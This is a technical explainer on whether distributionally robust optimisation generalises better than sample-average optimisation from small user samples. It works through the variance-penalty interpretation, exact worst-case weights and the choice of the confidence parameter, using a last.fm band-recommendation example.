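# Does distributionally robust optimisation generalise better than average-case optimisation from a small sample of users?

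## What are the two methods, and what does it mean to generalise to unseen users?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making one decision when the relevant probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from a limited sample. The decision-maker assumes that the sample may be misleading and plans for an unfavourable version of it. In the more usual method, sample-average optimisation, the decision-maker treats the sample as representative and chooses the option with the best average over the observations.

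A music service might want to feature k bands to all its listeners but have play counts for only n of them. It must then predict from those counts what the other listeners will like. Staib, Wilder and Jegelka (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, studied this problem experimentally with last.fm records covering roughly 360,000 users and 160,000 bands. They drew 1,000 listeners at random, used those listeners' records to choose the bands, and evaluated the choice on the remaining users.

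The value of a set of bands S to listener i, written $f_i(S)$, is here the number of times the listener has played whichever band in S they play most. In a good set, most people therefore find at least one band they like a lot. The population value of S is the average of $f_i(S)$ over the whole population. The sample average is the same average over only the n observed listeners (called training users in machine learning). Everyone else is held out, which means the designer does not look at their play counts until the choice of S is final.

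This all assumes independent random sampling, meaning that training and held-out listeners come from the same population and no draw affects another. For a set fixed in advance, the sample average is then right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If play counts have a standard deviation of 500 across listeners, an average over 1,000 listeners is typically off by about 16 plays, and an average over 360,000 by less than one. The held-out average is therefore a very good estimate of the population value.

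### The two objectives

Sample-average optimisation solves

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(S).$$

Machine learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and operations researchers call it sample average approximation (SAA). DRO puts a minimum inside the maximum:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i f_i(S),\qquad \mathcal{P}=\Big\{p:\ p_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i=1,\ \tfrac12\sum_i (np_i-1)^2\le\rho\Big\}.$$

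The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the chi-squared ball, and the number ρ, the confidence parameter, fixes its size. Many problems come with losses in place of rewards, such as the errors of a classifier with parameters θ on data points $X_i$. The signs then flip. ERM minimises the average loss, and the robust version, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, analyse, is

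$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\ell(\theta,X_i).$$

The inner problem is usually described as an adversary's move. After the designer chooses a set of bands, the adversary chooses the weights $p_i$ that make that set look worst. The adversary can only reweight the observed listeners, so it cannot add a listener with tastes nobody in the sample has or change anyone's play counts.

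The ball limits how far the weights may move. Staib and colleagues used n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, so the squares of $np_i-1$ may sum to at most 20. That is enough to double the weights of ten listeners and remove ten others, to raise half the weights by 14% and lower the rest by 14%, or to count one listener about five and a half times.

Suppose a recommender must choose one of two bands for four listeners. Band A has play counts of 12, 0, 0 and 0, and band B has 3, 3, 3 and 2. The averages are 3 and 2.75, so average-case optimisation picks A. DRO instead compares the bands under the worst weighting of listeners that ρ allows. With ρ set to one half, the adversary lowers A's average to 0.40 by cutting the weight of the listener with 12 plays from 25% to about 3% and spreading the difference over the other three. B's average falls only to 2.53 because its play counts are nearly equal, so DRO picks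 B. Whether B is the better choice depends on how many unseen listeners resemble the one who played A 12 times, which can't be determined from a sample of four.

### Where DRO came from

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to two older ones. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programming, which seeks the decision with the best expected result under a known probability distribution, but in practice hardly anyone knows the distribution. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and seeks the decision that does best under the worst outcome in a given set. This standard can be too cautious to be useful.

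Herbert Scarf had already proposed an approach between them in 1958. In his model, a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand orders the amount of stock that maximises expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the present name became dominant after Delage and Ye used it for this approach in a 2010 paper.

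Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so sets like Scarf's include many that ample data would rule out. Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, instead used the set of all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, usually the observed sample. The chi-squared ball, with radius ρ, is one such set. When ρ = 0, it contains only the reference distribution, so DRO is the same as sample-average optimisation. DRO becomes worst-case optimisation over the sample at ρ = n(n−1)/2, which is 499,500 for a thousand listeners, because the set then includes distributions that put all the weight on the least satisfied listener.

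### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The sample average is unbiased for a set of bands fixed in advance, but not for the set chosen because it scored highest in the sample. A set can score highest because it is good or because the sample happened to contain its fans, and choosing the highest scorer selects for both.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its best-known name. In its illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty such options, the highest averages about 2. A catalogue of 160,000 bands contains some 680 trillion sets of three. These sets overlap heavily, so they provide fewer than 680 trillion independent chances for a set to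 score well by luck, but still a great many.

The general argument takes one line. Let $\hat f(S)$ be the sample average of S and $\hat S$ the set that maximises it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(\hat S)\big]\ \ge\ \max_S f_P(S)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[f_P(\hat S)\big],$$

where $f_P$ is the population value and the expectations run over samples. The left-hand inequality is Jensen's, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies to exactly this bias: the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The right-hand one holds because no choice can beat the best set. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, connect the gap to what machine learning researchers know as overfitting, where the loss on test data exceeds the loss on training data. More data narrows it, though the numerical experiments in *Bias Reduction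 in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) show that in many cases it shrinks slowly and can stay significant at large sample sizes.

It is tempting to conclude that sample-average optimisation picks badly. That does not follow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recomputed the expected disappointment for three options whose true values lie further and further apart:

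| Separation of the true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment is greatest in the top row, where all three options are equally good, so it does not matter which is chosen. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would not improve the choice, because the ranking would stay the same.

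Choosing by sample average does real harm only when some options have noisier averages than others. Suppose ten sets of bands have a true value of 100 and a standard error of 1, and ten others have a true value of 95 and a standard error of 10, all with independent errors. The best-looking steady set will show about 101.5 and the best-looking noisy one about 110, so a designer who goes by the sample average will usually pick a noisy set and lose 5. DRO can help here because its worst-case reweighting acts much like a penalty on variance, which lowers the noisy sets' scores far more. But if the noisy sets had a true value of 105, the same penalty would steer the designer away from the better choice. Both situations are possible under i.i.d. sampling, so that assumption alone is not enough to show that DRO will help.

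### What "generalises better" can mean

If we reran the whole procedure 64 times, each time with a fresh sample of 1,000 listeners, each rerun would yield one set of bands and one held-out average. A designer might want three things from the results.

One sense of generalising better is having a higher held-out mean, so that unseen listeners get more from the chosen sets on average over the 64 reruns. Most people have this in mind when they ask whether a method generalises.

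A designer might also want low between-user variance within a single rerun. Once the bands are fixed, some held-out listeners benefit a great deal from them and others do not benefit at all, and between-user variance measures that spread.

Between-sample variance is the spread of the 64 held-out averages. If it is low, the designer's result depends little on which thousand listeners were sampled, and this report calls that "consistency". (Statisticians use the word to mean convergence to the right answer as n grows.) A designer can be consistent without pleasing listeners. One who ignores the data and features the same three bands every time has a between-sample variance of zero, even if listeners dislike the bands.

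Published results do not always separate between-user variance from between-sample variance. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) argue that DRO should be judged by the variance of the out-of-sample reward as well as its mean. They compute that variance over a fresh training sample and a fresh observation together. By the law of total variance, it is the sum of the average between-user variance and the between-sample variance, so a fall in the total does not show which part fell. They still make a good case for looking beyond the mean. In a portfolio problem with 50 monthly observations of ten assets, every level of robustness they tried lowered the estimated mean slightly and the variance substantially.

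Another aim is to produce a certificate, which is a bound computed from the sample that the population value of the chosen option satisfies with high probability. The error that matters is the true value being worse than the bound. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) defines "out-of-sample disappointment" as the probability that the true expected cost of a decision exceeds the predicted cost. The sample average is a poor certificate by this standard, because it underestimates the true expected cost about half the time, even for a decision fixed in advance.

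The simplest argument for a DRO certificate, which Liu and colleagues set out, is that if the set of distributions contains the true one with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the true loss is no higher than the worst case over the set. This argument fails for the listeners because the ball contains only reweightings of the thousand observed people. The true population includes 359,000 others, so the true distribution is never inside the ball. The guarantee has to come from the behaviour of averages instead. For bounded losses and under conditions on the class of options, Duchi and Namkoong show that the population loss of the robust choice is at most its worst-case value plus a term of order ρ/n, with probability at least $1-C_1e^{-\rho}$, where $C_1$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Such a bound can be reliable even when the chosen set of bands is mediocre.

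### Sampling error, a changed population and named groups

So far, the only problem has been that a random sample may not represent the population it was drawn from. Researchers also use DRO, with almost the same formulas, when the system will serve a different population from the one that supplied the data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish the two uses by how the radius of the ball depends on n.

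The ball above has radius ρ/n, measured as a distance between distributions. With ρ = 10, the radius is 0.01 for a thousand listeners and 0.0001 for a hundred thousand. As data accumulate, the adversary weakens and the robust objective approaches the ordinary population average. This suits sampling error, which also shrinks as n grows. However, observing more of this year's listeners does not shrink the gap between them and next year's, so a designer who fears a changed population keeps the radius fixed. The objective then stays focused on the worst-served part of the population even with unlimited data. In their experiments, Duchi and Namkoong often found that this improved results on hard cases and rare subpopulations but made the average moderately worse.

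Group DRO is further from the running example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assume that every training example has a group label, and they minimise the average loss of the group that fares worst. The music service could, for example, group listeners by country and choose the bands that do best in the least satisfied country. The adversary can shift weight between countries but not between listeners within a country, and it can ignore a country's size. On a data set of celebrity photographs, with training stopped early, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%. This is a large gain for a labelled minority, but it isn't evidence that using DRO on a small random sample raises the population mean.

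## Why does a worst-case reweighting of the observed users act as a penalty on variance?

The adversary lowers the weighted average value of the chosen bands by moving weight from listeners who like them to listeners who don't. If every listener gets the same value from the bands, moving weight changes nothing, and the more their values differ, the more each shift lowers the average. For the chi-squared ball, the total drop is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of value across listeners, as long as nobody in the sample lies too far above the average.

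### The derivation

Fix one set of bands and write $z_i$ for the value it gives to listener i, $\bar z$ for the sample mean, and $s^2=\frac1n\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)^2$ for the sample variance. Duchi and Namkoong give the argument for losses, and it works for rewards with the signs turned round. They split each weight into an equal share and a perturbation, $p_i=\frac1n+u_i$. The constraints on p then become constraints on u:

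$$\sum_i u_i=0,\qquad \sum_i u_i^2\le\frac{2\rho}{n^2},\qquad u_i\ge-\frac1n.$$

The perturbations sum to zero because the weights must still sum to one. The bound on their squares is the chi-squared ball, since $np_i-1=nu_i$. The last constraint keeps every weight non-negative.

Because the perturbations sum to zero, subtracting the constant $\bar z$ from every value makes no difference to their weighted sum, and the adversary's objective becomes

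$$\sum_i p_iz_i=\bar z+\sum_i u_i(z_i-\bar z).$$

Ignore the non-negativity constraint for the moment. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of products of two lists of numbers is never larger in size than the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares. The list of perturbations has length at most $\sqrt{2\rho}/n$, and the list of deviations $z_i-\bar z$ has length $\sqrt n\,s$. So

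$$\sum_i u_i(z_i-\bar z)\ \ge\ -\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}}{n}\cdot\sqrt n\,s\ =\ -\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

The adversary reaches this limit by spending the whole budget and making each perturbation proportional to the listener's deviation, with the opposite sign. That gives the worst-case weights and the worst-case value:

$$p_i=\frac1n\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;\frac{z_i-\bar z}{s}\right),\qquad \min_{p}\sum_i p_iz_i=\bar z-\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

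The penalty is $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard error $s/\sqrt n$. At ρ = 10 this is about 4.5 standard errors, or 71 plays for a thousand listeners whose play counts have a standard deviation of 500. In the earlier illustration, this penalty would lower the score of the best-looking steady set to about 97 and that of the best-looking noisy set to about 65, so DRO would choose a steady set.

A listener's worst-case weight falls linearly as their value rises. With a thousand listeners and ρ = 10, each standard deviation above the mean lowers the weight by 14% of an equal share, and each one below raises it by the same amount. This holds for the chi-squared ball, and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same linear tilt, as a first approximation for small balls, for a wide family of distances between distributions called φ-divergences. In larger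 balls, members of the family behave differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, makes the weights exponential in the value, so they shrink without reaching zero while its constraint binds. Under the chi-squared ball the weights can reach zero, and the variance formula then no longer holds.

The variance term has a minus sign because the adversary chooses the weights that are worst for the designer. Jiang and Xie proposed a "distributionally favourable" variant in 2024 that shifts the weights in the designer's favour instead, and *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that this turns the variance penalty into a bonus.

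### When a weight would go negative

For a listener far enough above the mean, the formula for $p_i$ gives a negative number, which no reweighting can achieve. Every weight stays non-negative exactly when

$$\frac{z_i-\bar z}{s}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\rho}}\quad\text{for every listener } i.$$

So the variance formula is exact if no user lies more than $\sqrt{n/2\rho}$ sample standard deviations above the mean. For a thousand listeners and ρ = 10, the limit is 7.07 standard deviations.

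But play counts are very uneven. Suppose ten of the thousand listeners have played a band 1,000 times each and nobody else has played it at all. The mean is 10, the standard deviation is about 99.5, and the fans lie almost ten standard deviations above the mean. The variance formula gives a worst case of −4.1 plays, which is impossible. The true worst case is zero, because with a budget of ρ = 10 the adversary can give all ten fans zero weight. The same budget is enough to remove the fans of any band with fewer than 20 equally keen fans in the sample.

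Duchi and Namkoong bound the error when the formula fails. If all values lie in an interval of length M, then

$$\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}-\frac{2M\rho}{n}\right\}\ \le\ \bar z-\min_p\sum_i p_iz_i\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

The true worst case is therefore never below the variance formula and never more than $2M\rho/n$ above it. This possible error becomes small relative to the penalty in large samples, because it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the penalty only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

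The bound is much weaker in small samples. Its proof shows that the formula is exact if $s^2$ is at least $2\rho M^2/n$. If $s^2$ is smaller, the left-hand side is zero, which guarantees only that the adversary cannot raise the average. With play counts of up to 10,000 and the other numbers as before, $2M\rho/n$ is 200 plays, almost three times the penalty of 71, so the bound places the reduction between 0 and 71 plays.

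Papers that use the formula do not always state its condition, which is that the non-negativity constraints are inactive. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* does restrict the formula to this case. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), the corresponding lemma covers any policy, and its derivation uses a dual function that lets weights go negative. A lemma in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) likewise treats the loss version as an identity at every radius. Where a weight would go negative, these formulas overstate the adversary's power, so they give a valid but conservative bound rather than the exact value of the robust problem.

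### A worked example with five users

If five users get values of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 from an option, the mean is 4, the variance is 8, and the top user is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how the adversary reweights these users as the ball grows.

| ρ | Worst-case weights on 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Worst-case value | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
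| 0.5 | 0.327, 0.263, 0.200, 0.137, 0.074 | 2.735 | 2.735 |
| 1.25 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100, 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0.472, 0.324, 0.176, 0.028, 0 | 1.517 | 1.470 |
| 4 | 0.639, 0.333, 0.028, 0, 0 | 0.778 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.657 |

The two right-hand columns agree up to ρ = 1.25, where the top user's weight reaches zero. At ρ = 2 the variance formula would give that user a weight of −0.053. The adversary can't go below zero, so it uses the rest of its budget to move weight among the other four users, which lowers the average less per unit of budget. At ρ = 10 all the weight is on the user who gets nothing, and the variance formula gives a result lower than any value in the sample.

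*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses an exact formula for rewards that also gives the result at ρ = 2. The formula caps the values at some level α, subtracts the usual standard-deviation penalty from the mean of the capped values, and takes the α that gives the highest result. Here the best cap is about 6.37. It lowers the top user's value from 8 to 6.37, the mean to 3.67 and the standard deviation to 2.41, so the penalised mean is 1.517, as in the table. For any one option, DRO therefore counts very high values only up to a ceiling and applies the variance penalty to the capped values.

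### Finding the worst weights exactly

In the table, users drop out in order from the top. Staib and colleagues prove that this always happens, and they use it to compute the worst case at any variance. Sort the values so that $z_1<\dots<z_n$, and let $\bar z_m$ and $s_m^2$ be the mean and variance of the lowest m. Their Lemma 2.2 covers distinct values and any ρ below n(n−1)/2. It gives the worst-case value as

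$$\min_{m:\ \alpha_m>0}\left\{\bar z_m-\min\left(\sqrt{\alpha_m s_m^2},\ \frac{s_m^2}{z_m-\bar z_m}\right)\right\},\qquad \alpha_m=\frac{2\rho m}{n^2}+\frac mn-1.$$

The adversary chooses the number of users to keep, m. Dropping the other n − m and weighting the remaining users equally uses n(n−m)/(2m) of the budget, and $\alpha_m$ is positive only if ρ exceeds that amount. The adversary uses the rest of the budget to tilt the weights within the group, which lowers the value by $\sqrt{\alpha_m s_m^2}$. The other term in the inner minimum limits the tilt to the point where the highest-valued user still in the group reaches zero weight.

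For the five users at ρ = 2, dropping one user uses 0.625 of the budget, dropping two uses 1.667, and dropping three would need 3.75, which exceeds it. The adversary can therefore keep five, four or three users. With all five, it can lower the mean by at most 2 before the top user's weight reaches zero, which gives a value of 2.000. With four, the mean is 3 and the tilt lowers it by another 1.483, to 1.517. With three, the mean is 2, but the remaining budget is so small that the tilt lowers it only to 1.538. The adversary keeps four because that gives the lowest value.

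The algorithm sorts the n values, computes every $\bar z_m$ and $s_m^2$ from running sums, evaluates the expression once for each m, and returns the weights for the m with the lowest value. Sorting takes O(n log n) operations and the other steps take O(n), so the total is O(n log n).

Earlier methods found the worst-case weights only approximately. These weights determine the direction in which an optimiser should change the option, and Staib and colleagues point out that two sets of weights can give nearly equal objective values but very different gradients. A step based on nearly worst-case weights may therefore fail to improve the worst case.

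The sorting takes almost no time for a thousand users, but it becomes slow with very large data sets because the optimiser repeats it at every step. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega, 2018) addresses this by solving the inner problem on a small random subset of the data and enlarging the subset as the optimisation proceeds.

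### Why not penalise the variance directly?

Maurer and Pontil proposed exactly that in 2009. Their reason was a familiar kind of probability bound, which Staib and colleagues write for rewards as

$$f_P(S)\ \ge\ \hat f(S)-C_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(f(S))}{n}}-\frac{C_2}{n}.$$

If the population value is unlikely to fall below this line, a designer might as well choose the option for which the line is highest, with the sample variance standing in for the unknown population variance. For a single option and a failure probability of δ, $C_1$ can be $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$, which matches the DRO penalty when ρ = log(1/δ). (What this implies for choosing ρ comes in the next section.)

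Maurer and Pontil recognised that nobody knew how to optimise the penalised objective in general. Optimisers can reliably minimise a convex function, which curves upwards everywhere and so has no false minimum to get stuck in. But the standard deviation of a convex loss usually isn't convex, and according to Ghosh and colleagues it can be non-convex even when the loss is strongly convex.

In an example from Duchi and Namkoong, the loss is the distance |θ − X| between a guess θ and a data point X that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to two separate minima of 0.71 at θ = ±0.25, and rises to 1.41 at θ = ±2. Beyond ±2 it stays at 1.41, because moving θ farther from 0 raises every loss by the same amount.

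If the losses are convex in θ, the worst-case objective is also convex for every ρ. This is because a weighted average of convex losses is convex for any fixed weights p, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. On any interval of θ where the variance formula is exact, it equals the worst-case objective and is therefore convex too. The formula can be non-convex only where some user's weight would have to be negative.

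The non-negativity constraint also ensures that giving more to one user can never lower the worst case. Suppose the top user in the five-user example gets 12 instead of 8, with everyone else unaffected. At ρ = 2 the worst case stays at 1.517, but the variance formula falls from 1.470 to 1.117, so a designer who maximised the formula would reject a change that helps one user and harms nobody.

Each listener's value for a set of bands is submodular, or has diminishing returns, which means that adding a band to a larger set helps no more than adding it to a smaller one. The average over listeners is also submodular, which is why simple greedy methods do well on it. A variance penalty can destroy this property. For example, one listener might like only band a and another only band b, with each getting a value of 1 from the band they like. If the objective is the mean minus c standard deviations,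 adding b to the empty set contributes (1 − c)/2, but adding b to {a} contributes (1 + c)/2, because the second band removes the inequality that the first one created.

DRO doesn't fully solve this problem. In the two-listener example, the variance formula is exact for any c up to 1, so the worst-case objective has the same increasing returns. But if the weights are held fixed, the objective is again an average of submodular functions. Staib and colleagues use this property by giving each band a probability of being included. Their algorithm computes the exact worst-case weights, raises the probabilities that help most under those weights, and repeats.

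When the sample variance is high enough, they show that the result reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best value for this relaxed problem, minus an error that shrinks with the number of steps. The final output is a distribution over sets, and converting the probabilities into that distribution can in theory reduce the value by the same factor again. The guarantee for sets is therefore much weaker than the one for convex losses, where the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to the best robust value.

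### Discounting heavy users, stressing badly fitted ones

With losses the adversary wants the average to be high, so the sign of the tilt changes:

$$p_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;\frac{z_i-\bar z}{s}\right),\qquad \max_p\sum_i p_iz_i=\bar z+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

The formula is now exact if no user is more than $\sqrt{n/2\rho}$ standard deviations *below* the mean. The two cases are mirror images on symmetric data like the five users above, but real play counts and losses usually have a long tail on one side.

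Suppose five users have values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the ordinary average is 2, and let ρ = 2. If the values are play counts, where higher is better, the adversary gives the user with 10 plays zero weight, and the worst-case average is 0. If they are prediction errors, where lower is better, the adversary raises the weight on the user with the error of 10 from 20% to 56%, more than the other four users combined, and the worst-case average is 5.58.

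The result depends on which end of the scale has the long tail, not on whether the numbers are called rewards or losses. A designer who defined each listener's loss as 10,000 minus their play count would get the same weights as before, with heavy listeners discounted.

The variance penalty also tends to apply in full to losses with a long upper tail. A loss that cannot be negative can lie at most $\bar z$ below the mean. If the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean, nobody is more than one standard deviation below it, so the formula is exact for every ρ up to n/2, which is 500 for a thousand users. But with play counts, a few obsessive fans can break the condition at ρ = 10.

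For the music service, DRO therefore favours bands that many listeners like somewhat over bands that a few listeners play constantly, as in the earlier choice between bands A and B. In classification, by contrast, Duchi and Namkoong describe the robust objective as giving more weight to rarer and harder examples, since these contribute most to the variance of the loss. An example can also be hard because its label is wrong, which matters for trained models (see the section on neural networks).

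### How many users does exactness need?

Duchi and Namkoong show that, for a single option fixed in advance, the variance formula is exact with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in n, once n passes a threshold. The threshold is roughly $44M^2/\sigma^2$ in their published theorem, where σ is the population standard deviation, and $44\rho M^2/\sigma^2$ in their preprint's proof. Some dependence on ρ is unavoidable, because a large enough ball always lets the adversary remove the top user.

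A designer who searches over many sets needs the formula to hold for all of them at once. Lemma 2.1 of Staib and colleagues covers this case. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that DRO and variance regularisation coincide for every set S of at most k bands that satisfies

$$\sigma(S)\ \ge\ \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\,\max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{32}{7}\rho},\ \sqrt{36\big(\log\tfrac1\delta+|V|\log(25k)\big)}\right\},$$

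where B is the highest possible value and |V| is the number of candidate bands. The printed lemma has a variance on the left, but its proof treats that quantity as a standard deviation. The units also require this reading, because $B/\sqrt n$ is measured in plays and a variance in plays squared.

The arithmetic from here on is this reference's own. A quantity between 0 and B has a standard deviation of at most B/2, which it reaches when half the population gets 0 and half gets B. Even in this most favourable case, n must be at least four times the square of the maximum above. With 100 candidate bands, k = 3 and a 5% chance of failure, at least about 62,600 users are needed for the condition to hold for any set. If the standard deviation is B/20, the requirement rises to about 6.3 million. For a catalogue of 160,000 bands, even the most favourable case needs about 99 million listeners, but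 the last.fm data contain about 360,000. The lemma therefore can't show that DRO and variance regularisation coincide in a sample of 1,000.

Most of this requirement comes from the method of proof. Staib and colleagues prove the result for every fractional mix of bands in the relaxed problem, and the number of mixes they have to control grows exponentially with the number of candidates. But only about 167,000 sets of up to three bands can be chosen from 100 candidates. Applying the same concentration inequality to those sets alone, with ρ = 10, lowers the most favourable requirement from 62,600 users to about 2,200.

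A designer can check whether the variance formula is exact for a given set without these theorems, by finding the listener with the highest value and comparing their number of standard deviations above the mean with $\sqrt{n/2\rho}$. If the listener is over this limit, the sorting algorithm still returns the correct worst case, but DRO penalises the set somewhat less than the variance formula would.

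## What does the confidence parameter control, and how should it be set?

The confidence parameter ρ determines how many standard errors DRO subtracts from an option's sample average. Staib and colleagues set it to 10 and describe this as a failure probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. That probability applies to one set of bands chosen before seeing the data, but DRO uses the data to choose its bands, so the bound can be much more likely to fail for the set it chooses.

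### Where e^(−ρ) comes from

Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that a sample average lands far above the true mean. For n independent values between 0 and B, with true mean μ and variance σ²,

$$\Pr\big[\bar z-\mu\ge\epsilon\big]\ \le\ \exp\left(-\frac{n\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2+\tfrac23B\epsilon}\right).$$

To get a bound that fails with probability at most δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve the resulting quadratic for ε. With $L=\log(1/\delta)$,

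$$\epsilon=\frac{BL}{3n}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{BL}{3n}\right)^2+\frac{2\sigma^2L}{n}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2L}{n}}+\frac{2BL}{3n}.$$

The first term on the right is the DRO penalty with ρ = L, except that it uses the population variance instead of the sample variance. Matching this term to the penalty gives ρ = log(1/δ), or δ = $e^{-\rho}$.

In their appendix, Staib and colleagues print the inequality with $\sigma^2+B\epsilon/3$ in the denominator, which is half what it should be. The printed version is false, because in a large sample it would limit the chance of an error of at least two standard errors to $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, while the chance under the normal distribution is 2.3%. They then use the constants from the correct inequality, so the slip doesn't affect their reading of ρ.

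The table compares $e^{-\rho}$ with the normal approximation, again for one fixed option. The third column is for a thousand users.

| ρ | Penalty in standard errors | Penalty in standard deviations | Failure probability from $e^{-\rho}$ | Failure probability from the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1.64 | 0.052 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |
| 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.077 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 139 |
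| 10 | 4.47 | 0.141 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 258,000 |
| 15 | 5.48 | 0.173 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 46 million |

A designer who wants an ordinary one-sided 95% bound for one option, and trusts the normal approximation, needs only ρ = 1.35.

Neither column is safe when a few users have extreme values. The DRO penalty leaves out the last term of Bernstein's inequality. For play counts of up to 10,000, with ρ = 10 and n = 1,000, that term is 67 plays, nearly as much as the 71-play penalty for a standard deviation of 500. The sample variance can also be far too low. Suppose an option causes a loss of 100 for one user in 2,000 and no loss for anyone else. The true average loss is 0.05, but a sample of 1,000 contains none of the affected users 61% of the time. Every observed loss is then zero, so the worst-case average is also zero and the failure rate is at least 61% for any ρ.

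### A bound for one option and a bound for the winner

If the designer shortlists 100 bands and wants the best three, there are 161,700 possible sets. Even if each set's penalised score has only a small chance of exceeding its true value, some may well exceed it, and those sets are more likely to be chosen because of the optimizer's curse.

The simplest remedy is a union bound. The chance that at least one score is too high is at most the sum of the separate chances. At ρ = 10 that sum is 161,700 × 0.000045, or 7.3, and a limit of 7.3 on a probability is no limit at all. To bring the sum down to 5%, the designer needs

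$$\rho=\log\frac{161{,}700}{0.05}\approx 15.$$

With ρ = 10 the same argument covers about 1,100 sets, enough for every choice of three bands from 19.

The penalty grows slowly with the number of options. Covering all 680 trillion sets of three in the full last.fm catalogue requires raising ρ from 15 to 37, which increases the penalty only from 5.5 to 8.6 standard errors. The union bound also overestimates the chance that at least one set fails, because overlapping sets tend to fail on the same samples. So ρ = 15 is probably more than this shortlist needs, though including the term omitted from Bernstein's inequality would raise the required value.

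Liu and colleagues give a counterexample showing that a bound can hold for each option fixed in advance (pointwise) without holding for all options at once (uniformly). The data are uniformly distributed on the interval from −1 to 1, the options form a continuum, and the ball uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. For any fixed option, the chance that the bound fails falls exponentially as the sample grows, but for the option that DRO selects, the bound fails with probability one at every radius below log 2. This happens because the options are so varied that, in effect, some option always looks good at the observed points and does badly elsewhere.

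### Complexity terms

Nobody can add up failure probabilities over a continuum of options, such as all the parameter settings of a classifier. Duchi and Namkoong instead count how many options are noticeably different. Their covering number N(ε) is the number of representative options needed so that every option has losses within ε of some representative's on every data point. They take the largest such number over all possible samples of 2n points. If losses have range M, then for any t ≥ log 12 and ρ ≥ 9t, every option f satisfies

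$$\mathbb{E}[f]\ \le\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_i p_if(X_i)+\frac{11M\rho}{3n}+\left(2+4\sqrt{\tfrac{2t}{n}}\right)\epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-2\,(3N(\epsilon)+1)\,e^{-t}$.

The covering number multiplies the failure probability, just as the number of sets did in the union bound, so the designer has to add its logarithm to t. For a model with d parameters, that logarithm grows roughly as d log n. Leaving constants aside, Duchi and Namkoong suggest

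$$\rho=\log\frac2\delta+d\log(2nDL),$$

where D is the diameter of the parameter set and L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. With ten parameters, a thousand users, DL = 1 and δ = 5%, the first term is 3.7 and the second is 76. Tightening δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only 3.9. In such a model, ρ mostly reflects how many different options the designer is searching over, and hardly at all how confident they want to be.

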